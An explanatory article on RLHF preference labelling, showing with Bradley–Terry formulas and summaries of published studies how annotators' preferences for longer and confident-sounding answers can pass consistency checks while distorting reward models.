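# Consistent but biased annotators: how preferences for length and confident wording pass agreement checks and distort reward models

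## Preference labels and the difference between consistent and correct

A large language model first learns by predicting text, but this training alone does not make it good at answering people. Developers therefore add a later stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hired annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they think is better, and the model learns to produce the kind of answer they choose. The two answers, with the annotator's mark, are called a preference pair.

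Most prompts have no answer key, so developers often check whether labels are consistent instead. They look at whether annotators agree with one another and whether they repeat their own choices. Annotators who habitually pick the longer or more confident-sounding answer can pass both checks, even though a model trained on their labels learns the wrong thing.

### From a choice to a training signal

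OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still a good example of the whole process. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. The contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the comparisons far outnumbered the roughly 33,000 prompts.

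The team trained a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which should be higher for the answer that people chose. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Nobody labelled anything in this step, so the annotators' preferences affected it only through the score.

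### Where laboratories still use human labels

Laboratories now have alternatives to trained reward models, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two. A rule-based reward checks a final answer against a known correct one. A language model can also judge whether an answer is correct, which helps when correct answers can take many forms, as proofs do. Laboratories still use reward models for preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

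NVIDIA used all three in the training described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Computer programs scored 1 if they passed a set of tests and 0 if they didn't, and another developer's language model checked answers in mathematics and science. For conversation, NVIDIA trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF, on a mixture that included "newly collected preference data". The final model then learned from this teacher and several other specialist models. The alignment teacher received 20% of the prompts in the first round of that learning and 30% in the second.

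The description of the alignment teacher does not specify who labelled the new data. NVIDIA was more explicit about an earlier release, whose reward model was itself a language model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that this model was trained on HelpSteer3 (a set of comparisons by human annotators), part of a public collection of about 140,000 human votes between chatbot answers, and some synthetic safety data. NVIDIA treated the recorded rankings and helpfulness scores as ground truth and rewarded the model for reproducing them. So a system can be trained using an AI judge that was itself trained to match human labels.

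Other developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", in a two-sentence section without numbers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data from reinforcement learning, which could include labels by people or by models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* explicitly mentions human-preference data. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, rule-based rewards are precise but cover only what a deterministic rule can express, so the company blends them with reward models. For human input, the report emphasises expert-written answers that serve as examples of style, rather than preference labels.

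Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Position* that human comparisons could fade away as automatic checks improve, but argue that preference data remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even reasoning models trained on checkable problems "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". These sources establish that preference labels are in use, but they are much weaker evidence of how many there are or how much of a current model's behaviour comes from them.

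### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the difference:

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

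The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, people choose A 50% of the time. They choose it 73% of the time when it is one point ahead, 95% when it is three points ahead, and 27% when it is one point behind. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that people choose A, which is how Ouyang and colleagues describe the output of their reward model.

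Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The training penalty for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and grows when it scores below. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and OpenAI's team had to set the zero point by hand.

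The score in this formula measures what people chose, so it measures quality only to the extent that people choose based on quality.

### An annotator who uses cues

A *cue* is a surface feature, such as length or confident wording, that an annotator may use in place of checking quality. Two cues fit into the same formula easily:

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \sigma(b_q \cdot \Delta\text{quality} + b_l \cdot \Delta\text{length} + b_c \cdot \Delta\text{confidence})$$

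Each Δ is A's value minus B's. The weight $b_q$ measures how strongly a real difference in quality affects the choice, and it is near zero for an annotator who cannot tell good answers from bad. The weight $b_l$ measures how much extra length affects the choice when the two answers are equally good and equally assertive. If it is positive, the annotator has a *length preference*. The weight $b_c$ measures the effect of assertive wording when quality and length are equal, and a positive value is a *confidence preference*. An annotator with this preference marks down a *hedge*, wording such as "I think" or "perhaps", even where the uncertainty is warranted.

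Some longer answers are better because the extra length covers a case that the shorter answer leaves out. That benefit belongs in Δquality, and the weight $b_l$ represents only the remaining effect of length on people's choices. Estimating $b_l$ therefore requires some independent measure of quality, not just a count of how often people choose the longer answer.

Collecting more votes per pair reduces the effect of random error, but it makes the result worse when annotators share a cue that outweighs quality. Suppose A is better than B by one point and $b_q$ is 1. An annotator with no cue weights chooses A 73% of the time, and the errors are random. If five such annotators judge the pair independently, the majority is right 88% of the time. Now suppose the annotators also have a length weight of 1 for every hundred words, and B is 200 words longer. The sum inside the brackets becomes 1 −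 2 = −1, so each annotator chooses A only 27% of the time, and the majority of five is right only 12% of the time.

Errors in real rating data can lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The ratings alone don't show which half was right about harm, but they do show that the inconsistency was not noise around a common average. A consistency test picked out the group that differed in this dataset, but it could miss annotators who prefer longer responses, because they may apply that preference consistently.

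### Reliability and validity

*Self-consistency* is how often an annotator gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. *Inter-annotator agreement* is how often different annotators give the same judgement on the same item, either as a raw rate or corrected for chance agreement. Both measure *reliability*, which is how repeatable a measurement is across occasions or annotators. *Validity* is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, here the quality of the answer.

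An everyday case shows how far apart the two can be. A teacher wants to know which of two children is taller and measures both with their shoes on. One wears thick soles. The teacher can measure ten times and get the same order ten times, and a colleague with another tape will agree. If the soles add more than the difference in height, all of them name the wrong child. (A tape that reads two centimetres too long for everyone would do no harm, since the error drops out of the comparison. The trouble comes from an error that differs between the two things compared, as length and tone differ between two answers.)

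Much annotation is not even consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Repeat tests can detect this inconsistency, but not an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer also wanted answers people could act on. The same researchers point out that such an annotator may repeat their judgements very well, because they are real judgements about something other than what the developer meant.

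*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of language models as judges, found that one model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts but had a strong position bias. Over pairs shown in both orders, an unbiased judge should favor each position half the time, and this one was off by 0.192, roughly a 69–31 split. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for such judges, its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.289, where 1 is perfect. These results don't show how large the effect is in human annotators, but a person with a fixed bias can also be consistent without being correct.

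Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of annotators they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy. These figures measure how consistent and predictable the choices were, not whether they were correct. The team knew the difference mattered. It told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It also tested truthfulness separately. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into false answers, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. That is decent evidence that training on people's answers and choices can improve truthfulness. In the formula, $b_q$ can be well above zero even when a cue weight is also above zero.

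### Aligned and conflict pairs

Only some kinds of response pairs distinguish an annotator who judges quality from one who judges length. Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" The answer is about 70 °C.

In an *aligned pair*, the better answer also has the cue. For example, one answer gives 70 °C and explains in a paragraph how thin air lowers the boiling point, while the other is just "100 °C." An annotator who knows the physics and one who just picks the longer text both label the first answer as better.

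In a *conflict pair*, the worse answer has the cue. Suppose the correct answer is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is low", while the wrong one says 100 °C and adds a paragraph on the history of the Celsius scale. The two annotators then prefer different answers. Confident wording can create the same conflict, as when the correct answer is "I think it's around 70 °C" and the wrong one is "It is definitely 100 °C."

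The table uses the earlier numbers to show how this affects the checks. The better answer is again one quality point ahead, and the two answers differ by 200 words but are worded with equal confidence. Both annotators have a $b_q$ of 1, and the second also has a length weight of 1 per hundred words. Half the pairs are aligned and half are conflict pairs.

| Annotator | Correct on aligned pairs | Correct on conflict pairs | Correct overall | Same choice on a repeat |
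|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length preference | 73% | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| Length preference | 95% | 27% | 61% | 76% |

The annotator with the length preference is right less often but repeats their own choices more often. Two people with those weights would agree 76% of the time, compared with 61% for two people without the preference. A manager who hired for repeatability would therefore choose the less accurate annotators. On aligned pairs alone, the annotators with the length preference would also score higher on accuracy.

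These weights are invented, and the result depends on their size. If $b_l$ were small enough, the annotator would still choose the right answer on most conflict pairs, and a majority vote would recover it. Only experiments can show how large the weights are in real annotators.

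## Do human annotators prefer longer answers?

In most datasets researchers have examined, people choose the longer of two answers slightly more often, in about 54% to just over 60% of pairs. The difference shrinks or reverses when one answer is much longer than the other. It is harder to tell whether people prefer length itself or the longer answers are better, and fewer studies address that question.

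### How often the longer answer wins

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) is one of the largest comparisons. The researchers collected answers from 30 language models to questions in ten Indian languages. Each language had 20 questions, half about local culture and half about health and finance. This produced 21,690 pairs of answers. Three native speakers judged each pair on a smartphone, choosing one answer or a tie and recording a spoken reason. The majority vote decided the result. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

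The longer answer's share of wins rose at first with the difference in length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share stayed near 60% when the difference was between 40 and 100 words, and human annotators favoured the longer answer slightly more than GPT-4 did. Beyond 100 words, the share fell. The researchers capped answers at 300 words. They suspect that answers much longer than their competitors contained gibberish, because the models were weak in these languages. If so, the fall may not occur when annotators judge today's models, whose long answers probably contain much less gibberish.

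The human verdicts were also stable. When the team repeated 10% of the pairs with the order of the two answers swapped, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, found a similar pattern in Chinese. Their 29 annotators, all with a bachelor's degree, compared three answers at a time and could use any tool to check facts. They favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large, though Wen and colleagues describe these preferences as not very pronounced.

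The average lengths in their data are consistent with that. The table compares them with those in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 conversation pairs, which Oprea and Bâra (2026) re-analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray*.

| Data | Who chose | Chosen answers, mean characters | Rejected answers, mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHEEMS benchmark, public prompts | People | 438 | 454 |
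| CHEEMS benchmark, real users' prompts | People | 437 | 446 |
| CHEEMS training data | People | 440 | 433 |
| CHEEMS training data | GPT-4o | 458 | 394 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 956 | 940 |

In the CHEEMS benchmark, people chose answers that were slightly shorter on average than the ones they rejected. In the training data, their choices were longer by less than 2%. The difference in HH-RLHF is 16 characters, or about three words. (The HH-RLHF lengths appear to cover whole conversations, and the two versions of a conversation share most of their text. Three words are therefore a larger fraction of the final answer than the averages suggest, but they are still only three words.)

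Average lengths can hide how often the longer answer wins, because a few very short winners can cancel out many slightly longer ones. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead counted pairs in a test set from the same Anthropic data and found that the chosen answer was the longer one 58% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 58% chance of winning corresponds to a score lead of about a third of a point.

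### What remains after controlling for length

If people tend to prefer longer answers, a model can score better with them just by writing more. OpenAI dealt with this problem in an early project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trained models learned to write longer summaries than the posters' own. Annotators preferred the largest model's summaries to the posters' about 70% of the time.

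To find out how much of this came from length, the team fitted a logistic regression to its comparisons. The regression had two inputs: the source of each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In the notation used earlier, this is

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \sigma\left(m_A - m_B + b_l \cdot \log\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}\right)$$

where $m_A$ is a score for the model or person that wrote summary A. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and the formula predicts how often people would prefer one source to the other at equal length. The adjusted preference for the largest model was about 65%, a drop of about five percentage points. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

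The source scores capture only each writer's average quality. When one writer produces two summaries and the longer one covers more of the post, the regression attributes the benefit of that extra coverage to length. The weight $b_l$ therefore combines any preference for length with the value of extra content.

OpenAI also compared pairs of summaries by the same model, which removes differences between writers. Annotators preferred the longer summary 54%, 57% and 56% of the time for three different models. For the first model, the project's own researchers, who had written the labelling instructions, chose the longer summary at about the same rate as the annotators (55.5%, with a standard error of about four points). The longer summaries may have been slightly better, or both groups may have shared a bias.

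### Longer answers often contain more

Annotators with no length preference can still choose the longer answer about as often as the studies found. Suppose annotators ignore length and pick the better answer 73% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, they choose it about 55% of the time (0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27). If it is better in 70% of pairs, they choose it about 59% of the time.

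The same problem can hide a real bias. Suppose an annotator values the extra length at half a point and the difference in quality at one point. If the longer answer is better in only 30% of pairs, perhaps because weak models pad their answers, this annotator chooses the longer one 51% of the time and looks unbiased. The near-equal averages in the CHEEMS data therefore don't rule out a length preference.

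OpenAI's summaries of news articles show how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Annotators rated these summaries from 1 to 7. Summaries that copied the first three sentences of each article averaged 6.23, while the reference summaries, taken from the "highlights" on news sites, averaged 5.54. The copied summaries were about 50% longer. When Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to predict the copied summaries' score at the same length as the references, it fell to 5.68, so length seemed to explain 0.55 of the 0.69-point gap.

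The team then read a sample of the judgements. In 20 of 143 cases, annotators had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point of the article, and ten added information that wasn't in the article. Excluding the 20 cases would have closed about half a point of the gap. Faults in the content could therefore explain most of the gap that the regression had attributed to length, and the team concluded that the annotators' judgements were reasonable.

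*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides what makes an answer win into two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. To vary the two, the researchers prompted models to write different kinds of answer, such as a verbose one full of trivial information and tangents, or one that stayed on the core of the question. Language models then judged the answers, and the researchers concluded that length affects the verdict through information mass.

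This decomposition doesn't show which preferences count as bias, because more information is not always more useful. One person who asks for the boiling point of water on Everest may want just a number, while another may want to know why it is so low. A true paragraph about air pressure helps only the second. The right length depends on the request, which is why Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, vary their length correction with the prompt.

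Some features that people value also make answers longer. Watts and colleagues looked through individual cases and found that people tended to prefer answers with good formatting, everyday language and explanations that used examples. An annotator who likes examples will often choose the longer answer, even without caring about length.

### When length and correctness conflict

A better test uses conflict pairs, in which the worse answer is the longer one. OpenAI ran a similar test as part of its project. Some annotators were asked to improve existing summaries, and others compared each edit with the original without knowing which was which. The second group preferred the edit 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76.2% when it was shorter.

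The shorter edits are conflict pairs if the edits really were improvements. Annotators still chose the improved version about three times in four, so quality mattered more than length. If longer and shorter edits improved the summaries equally, the earlier formula gives about 1.6 points for quality and 0.4 for length. That assumption is doubtful because people who lengthen a summary often restore missing information, and these annotators' overall ratings closely tracked how much of the post a summary covered. So the true effect of length is probably smaller than 0.4 points.

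Summaries are also an easy case for this kind of test because the annotator can compare them with the original text. With a general question, the annotator may have to look for the answer elsewhere.

Wu and Aji (2023) set length against factual accuracy more directly in *Style Over Substance*. They had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers that deliberately contained factual errors, were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Overall, the answers with factual errors were rated higher than the short or ungrammatical ones. This ranking is worrying because a reader can notice that an answer is brief and ask for more, but may never notice a false statement. Marking down a short answer can still be reasonable, since it may be a bad answer.

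This is good evidence that annotators can undervalue correctness, but weaker evidence about the size of any preference for length, because the ranking depends on how short the short answers were and how serious the errors were. An annotator might reasonably prefer a full answer with one trivial error to a reply that omits half of what the user asked for.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. In the published version, 52% of the answers contained incorrect information and 77% were verbose. Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, and gave comprehensiveness and an articulate style as reasons. They overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

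Those figures are mixed evidence that people fall for long answers, though they are sometimes cited as proof. Participants did not prefer ChatGPT's answer in about two thirds of cases, and they caught the misinformation more often than they missed it. The sample was small, and ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in tone and organisation as well as length. The study does show that some people with relevant expertise will choose a thorough-looking answer and miss that it is wrong.

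*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of length. Participants saw a language model's answer to a question with an explanation, and judged how likely the answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. Participants judged one answer at a time. An annotator who compares two answers might notice that one is padded, so the effect on preference labels could differ in size from the effect on confidence.

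### Why annotators might rely on length

An annotator can see an answer's length before reading it, and may take it as a sign of effort or thoroughness. This is often a sensible guess. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, an annotator who can't evaluate the content will be right 60% of the time by always choosing it, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. The guess fails on conflict pairs, where the shorter answer is better, and a careful label would be most useful there.

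Checking an answer takes much more work. Annotators can notice a missing explanation just by reading, but they may have to look up a date to know it's wrong, and a long answer usually contains more claims to verify. In a separate task, the annotators in the Indian study had to search online to mark hallucinations, which are claims that a model has made up. Most found it easier to compare two answers, partly because they didn't have to evaluate every aspect in detail. Each item took about five minutes and paid ten rupees.

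The annotators' verdicts also suggest that factual problems didn't always decide the comparison. When both answers contained hallucinations according to the human ratings, people still picked a winner in 53% of cases. Those choices may have been reasonable, because one answer could be less wrong or more useful in other ways. But when annotators see no clear difference in accuracy, other features of the answers can affect the result more.

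More time and better tools might weaken annotators' preference for longer answers. The annotators in the Chinese study completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could look things up. They only weakly preferred longer answers. But the two projects also differed in their languages, models and instructions, and neither gave some annotators more time than others on the same answers. The effort of checking answers is a plausible cause of length preference, but these studies don't test it.

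Telling people to consider accuracy may not be enough. Wu and Aji asked their judges to rate separate aspects of each answer, including factual accuracy, instead of giving a single overall verdict. This made the language models' evaluations noticeably better on accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. This may be because asking people about accuracy doesn't give them the knowledge to judge it.

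### People compared with AI judges

Much of the strongest evidence of length bias comes from language models acting as judges. In the CHEEMS training data, the answers GPT-4o chose were 16% longer than those it rejected, even though it was instructed not to let length affect its evaluation. The answers human annotators chose were less than 2% longer, though the comparison isn't exact because the two groups labelled different prompts. When Wen and colleagues balanced GPT-4o's labels so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, a reward model trained on them predicted human choices better, and its accuracy on real users' prompts rose from 74.3% to 76.8%. This suggests that GPT-4o favoured longer answers more than the human annotators did.

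Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with HH-RLHF. People tended to choose the longer answer, and GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they did. When people chose the shorter answer, GPT-4 agreed much less often, because it still tended to pick the longer one. The researchers measured bias by this difference in agreement, with zero meaning that length made no difference. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Because the measure uses human choices as the standard, it captures only a model's bias beyond people's own.

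In the Indian data, by contrast, people leaned slightly more towards length than GPT-4 did. We therefore can't assume that people are always less affected than AI judges, or use a result about one kind of judge as an estimate for the other. The experiments on desirability and information mass, for example, used only AI judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), human raters leaned slightly against exaggerated surface features on average.

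The evidence suggests that people modestly prefer moderately longer answers and tend to miss errors in answers that look thorough. It is still unclear how much of that preference would remain if the answers were equally good. Steyvers and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that length itself affects people, but they measured how much people trusted an answer, not which of two answers they preferred.

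## Do human annotators prefer confident answers?

People miss more factual errors in assertive answers, and they give cautious answers lower scores. There is much less evidence that they like strong claims such as "I'm certain". In the preference data examined so far, annotators chose emphatic answers slightly less often than plain ones, and hedged answers less often than either. As with length, some of the preference against hedging may be good judgement, because hedged answers are often worse.

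### How assertive wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of machine-written answers and checked whether crowdworkers still noticed the mistakes. Five language models wrote a total of 1,500 product descriptions, "how to" instructions and summaries of news articles. The models often had a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic, or authoritative and persuasive. Other hidden instructions made the language simpler or more complex, and some answers had no style instruction.

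Three groups of crowdworkers then judged the answers. The first gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 5. The second marked whether it contained each of seven kinds of error. The third rated how assertive and complex it was, and these ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended. Nobody could join more than one group, so rating an answer's tone couldn't affect the quality score a person gave it.

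Changing an answer's tone can also change its accuracy, so the researchers needed to estimate the true error rates. They labelled 300 examples themselves for each type of error and treated these labels as the "expert" ones. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error. "Inconsistency" means that the answer misrepresents something in the prompt. The figures exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

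| Style instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the answers became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors, while the researchers found more. The researchers may have found fewer errors in the cautious answers because those answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The same pattern appeared when the researchers grouped answers by how assertive they sounded, regardless of the instruction that had produced them.

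The researchers' labels are only an estimate of the truth. The researchers proposed the hypothesis themselves, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five kinds of instruction, each error rate is based on about 60 answers, of which perhaps 6 to 15 were wrong, so the exact differences between rows are uncertain. The researchers may also have applied a stricter standard than the crowdworkers, but that alone wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew from about 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones.

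Lack of time may have contributed. Crowdworkers were supposed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in each answer. Many probably looked up very little and relied on how the answers sounded.

### Assertiveness and quality scores

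Answers that one group rated as more assertive tended to get higher quality scores from another group, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53.

These correlations don't show that an assertive tone raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that people may also perceive an answer as more assertive because it is good. The cautious instruction also made some answers worse in substance. When the prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. An annotator who gave that answer a low score was judging its content correctly.

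On average, answers written under the cautious instruction scored lowest, while the assertive instruction raised scores only slightly above those of answers with no instruction. Most of the difference in perceived quality therefore came from caution. Answers could also score well without sounding very assertive. At the same quality score, answers from Cohere's Command 52B were less assertive than those from Meta's Llama 2.

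A confidence preference, the positive weight $b_c$ in the choice formula, could arise in two ways. An annotator may like a firm tone, or may care only about accuracy but miss errors in assertive answers and so overrate them. The error marks are evidence for the second explanation. An annotator who missed an error would choose the hedged answer if someone pointed the error out, whereas one who likes the tone might not.

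### The annotators passed ordinary quality checks

Carelessness is not an obvious explanation. The crowdworkers were native English speakers with 100% approval ratings on earlier tasks. In the paper's first experiment, which didn't vary tone, Hosking and colleagues tested their attention by including answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time.

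Agreement in that experiment, measured with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. The paper describes both as good. The lower figure makes sense because finding a false claim takes more work than recognizing a refusal.

The paper reports these results only for the first experiment, so they don't directly describe the people who judged the assertive and cautious answers in the second. But the second experiment used a similar set-up, and there is no particular reason to expect its annotators to be much worse.

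In the attention test, annotators also marked more factual errors in answers to the wrong prompt than in the same model's other answers, even though the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. Answers to the wrong prompt are irrelevant, but they shouldn't contain more false statements. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which influences their judgement of each kind of error. The same process could make an answer that sounds authoritative seem accurate.

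Factual errors also had little effect on the overall scores in this experiment. The team used a regression to predict quality scores from the errors that a different group had marked. Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. Annotators can't penalise errors they miss, so these small effects may partly reflect how hard the errors were to find.

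### Strong claims and hedges in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for confident answers in the kind of labels developers use for training. They examined four public datasets: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise". Its name suggests that models supplied at least some of the data, so the results may not describe only human choices.

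The researchers counted hedges and *strengtheners*, which are expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure", in the chosen and rejected answers. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones, and hedges in 4.47% and 5.02%. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected answer, so annotators chose about 48% of the answers with strengtheners and 47% of those with hedges. By this measure, they treated the two almost alike.

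The difference is clearer in direct comparisons between types of answer. Annotators chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with strengtheners. They chose hedged answers 8% less often than answers with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of strong certainty. This is consistent with the tone experiment, where caution lowered the average quality score much more than assertiveness raised it.

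The penalty for hedging is small. A hedged answer beats a plain one about 45.5% of the time if "9% less often" means a gap of nine percentage points, or about 48% if it means a relative difference. In the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the plain answer a lead of 0.1 to 0.2 points, compared with about a third of a point for the longer answer in the Anthropic data described earlier. At most about 8% of the answers contained either kind of wording, so the datasets also offered few chances to observe a preference.

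The counts don't control for correctness, and differences in correctness could explain the whole penalty. In another part of the study, Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to answer multiple-choice exam questions and express their certainty. Answers with strengtheners were correct 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32% of the time. Suppose an annotator knows every correct answer, ignores tone, and chooses at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. Given one answer of each kind, this annotator would choose the one with the strengthener about 60% of the time, which is a larger difference than in the preference data.

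The accuracy figures come from exam questions, while the preference datasets contain summaries and conversations, so we can't subtract one effect from the other. The true penalty for expressing doubt could also be larger than the phrase counts suggest. The counts include "I think" both when it expresses doubt about a fact and when it introduces a friendly suggestion, which annotators have no reason to dislike.

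The team also tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. They had it score the opening words of possible answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with strengtheners 0.82 and hedged openings −1.86. If we read these scores on the Bradley–Terry scale, a plain opening would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time. The comparison with annotators is rough because the test used fragments rather than full answers, but the reward model penalised hedges much more heavily than the annotators' choices seem to justify.

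### Relying on an answer is different from preferring it

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to confident wording when they can't easily judge the content. They asked 25 people in the United States to imagine a trivia game with an AI assistant called Marvin. The questions were about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw only the beginning of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later.

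Participants relied on 89% of answers that began with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", and 86% of plain answers, but fewer than 10% of hedged ones. Moderately confident phrases fell in between. For example, 64% of participants relied on an answer that began "I believe it's". People apparently assume that an answer is confident unless its wording suggests otherwise, so a wrong answer can benefit from sounding confident even without a strengthener.

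Like the earlier experiment on longer explanations, this one measures trust, which can differ from preference. A hedge like "I'm not sure" should encourage people to look up the answer, and someone who does may still think the hedged answer was better because it warned them. The gap between 86% and 10% therefore doesn't measure how often an annotator would choose the plain answer over the hedged one.

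How people respond to hedges also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar trivia task with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. On average, participants relied on answers with strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

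The English figure is well below the 89% in the earlier study. The participants and the selection of phrases differed, so the exact rate of reliance probably doesn't generalise well. Participants also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues argue that readers discount hedges in Japanese because they are more common there. The penalty on hedges measured with English-speaking annotators may therefore differ in other languages.

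The same study offers a possible reason why a penalty on hedges is easier to find than a preference for strong claims. Before the trivia task, the team asked other people to judge how certain different phrases sounded. These raters mostly agreed on which phrases were weak, but often disagreed about whether a phrase was moderately or strongly confident. If annotators disagree about which phrases sound very confident, a preference for such phrases may largely average out, while a dislike of obvious hedges would not.

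### When confidence is a useful guide

Psychologists call the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge the *confidence heuristic*. It is reasonable when checking is difficult and confident answers really are correct more often. Suppose confident answers are correct with probability $p_c$ and hedged ones with probability $p_h$, independently of each other. If exactly one answer in a pair is correct, the chance that it is the confident one is

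$$\frac{p_c(1-p_h)}{p_c(1-p_h) + p_h(1-p_c)}$$

With the accuracies of 53% and 32% from the exam questions, the formula gives about 71%, so an annotator with no other information should choose the confident answer. If the two kinds of answer are equally accurate, the formula gives 50%, and confidence doesn't help the annotator choose.

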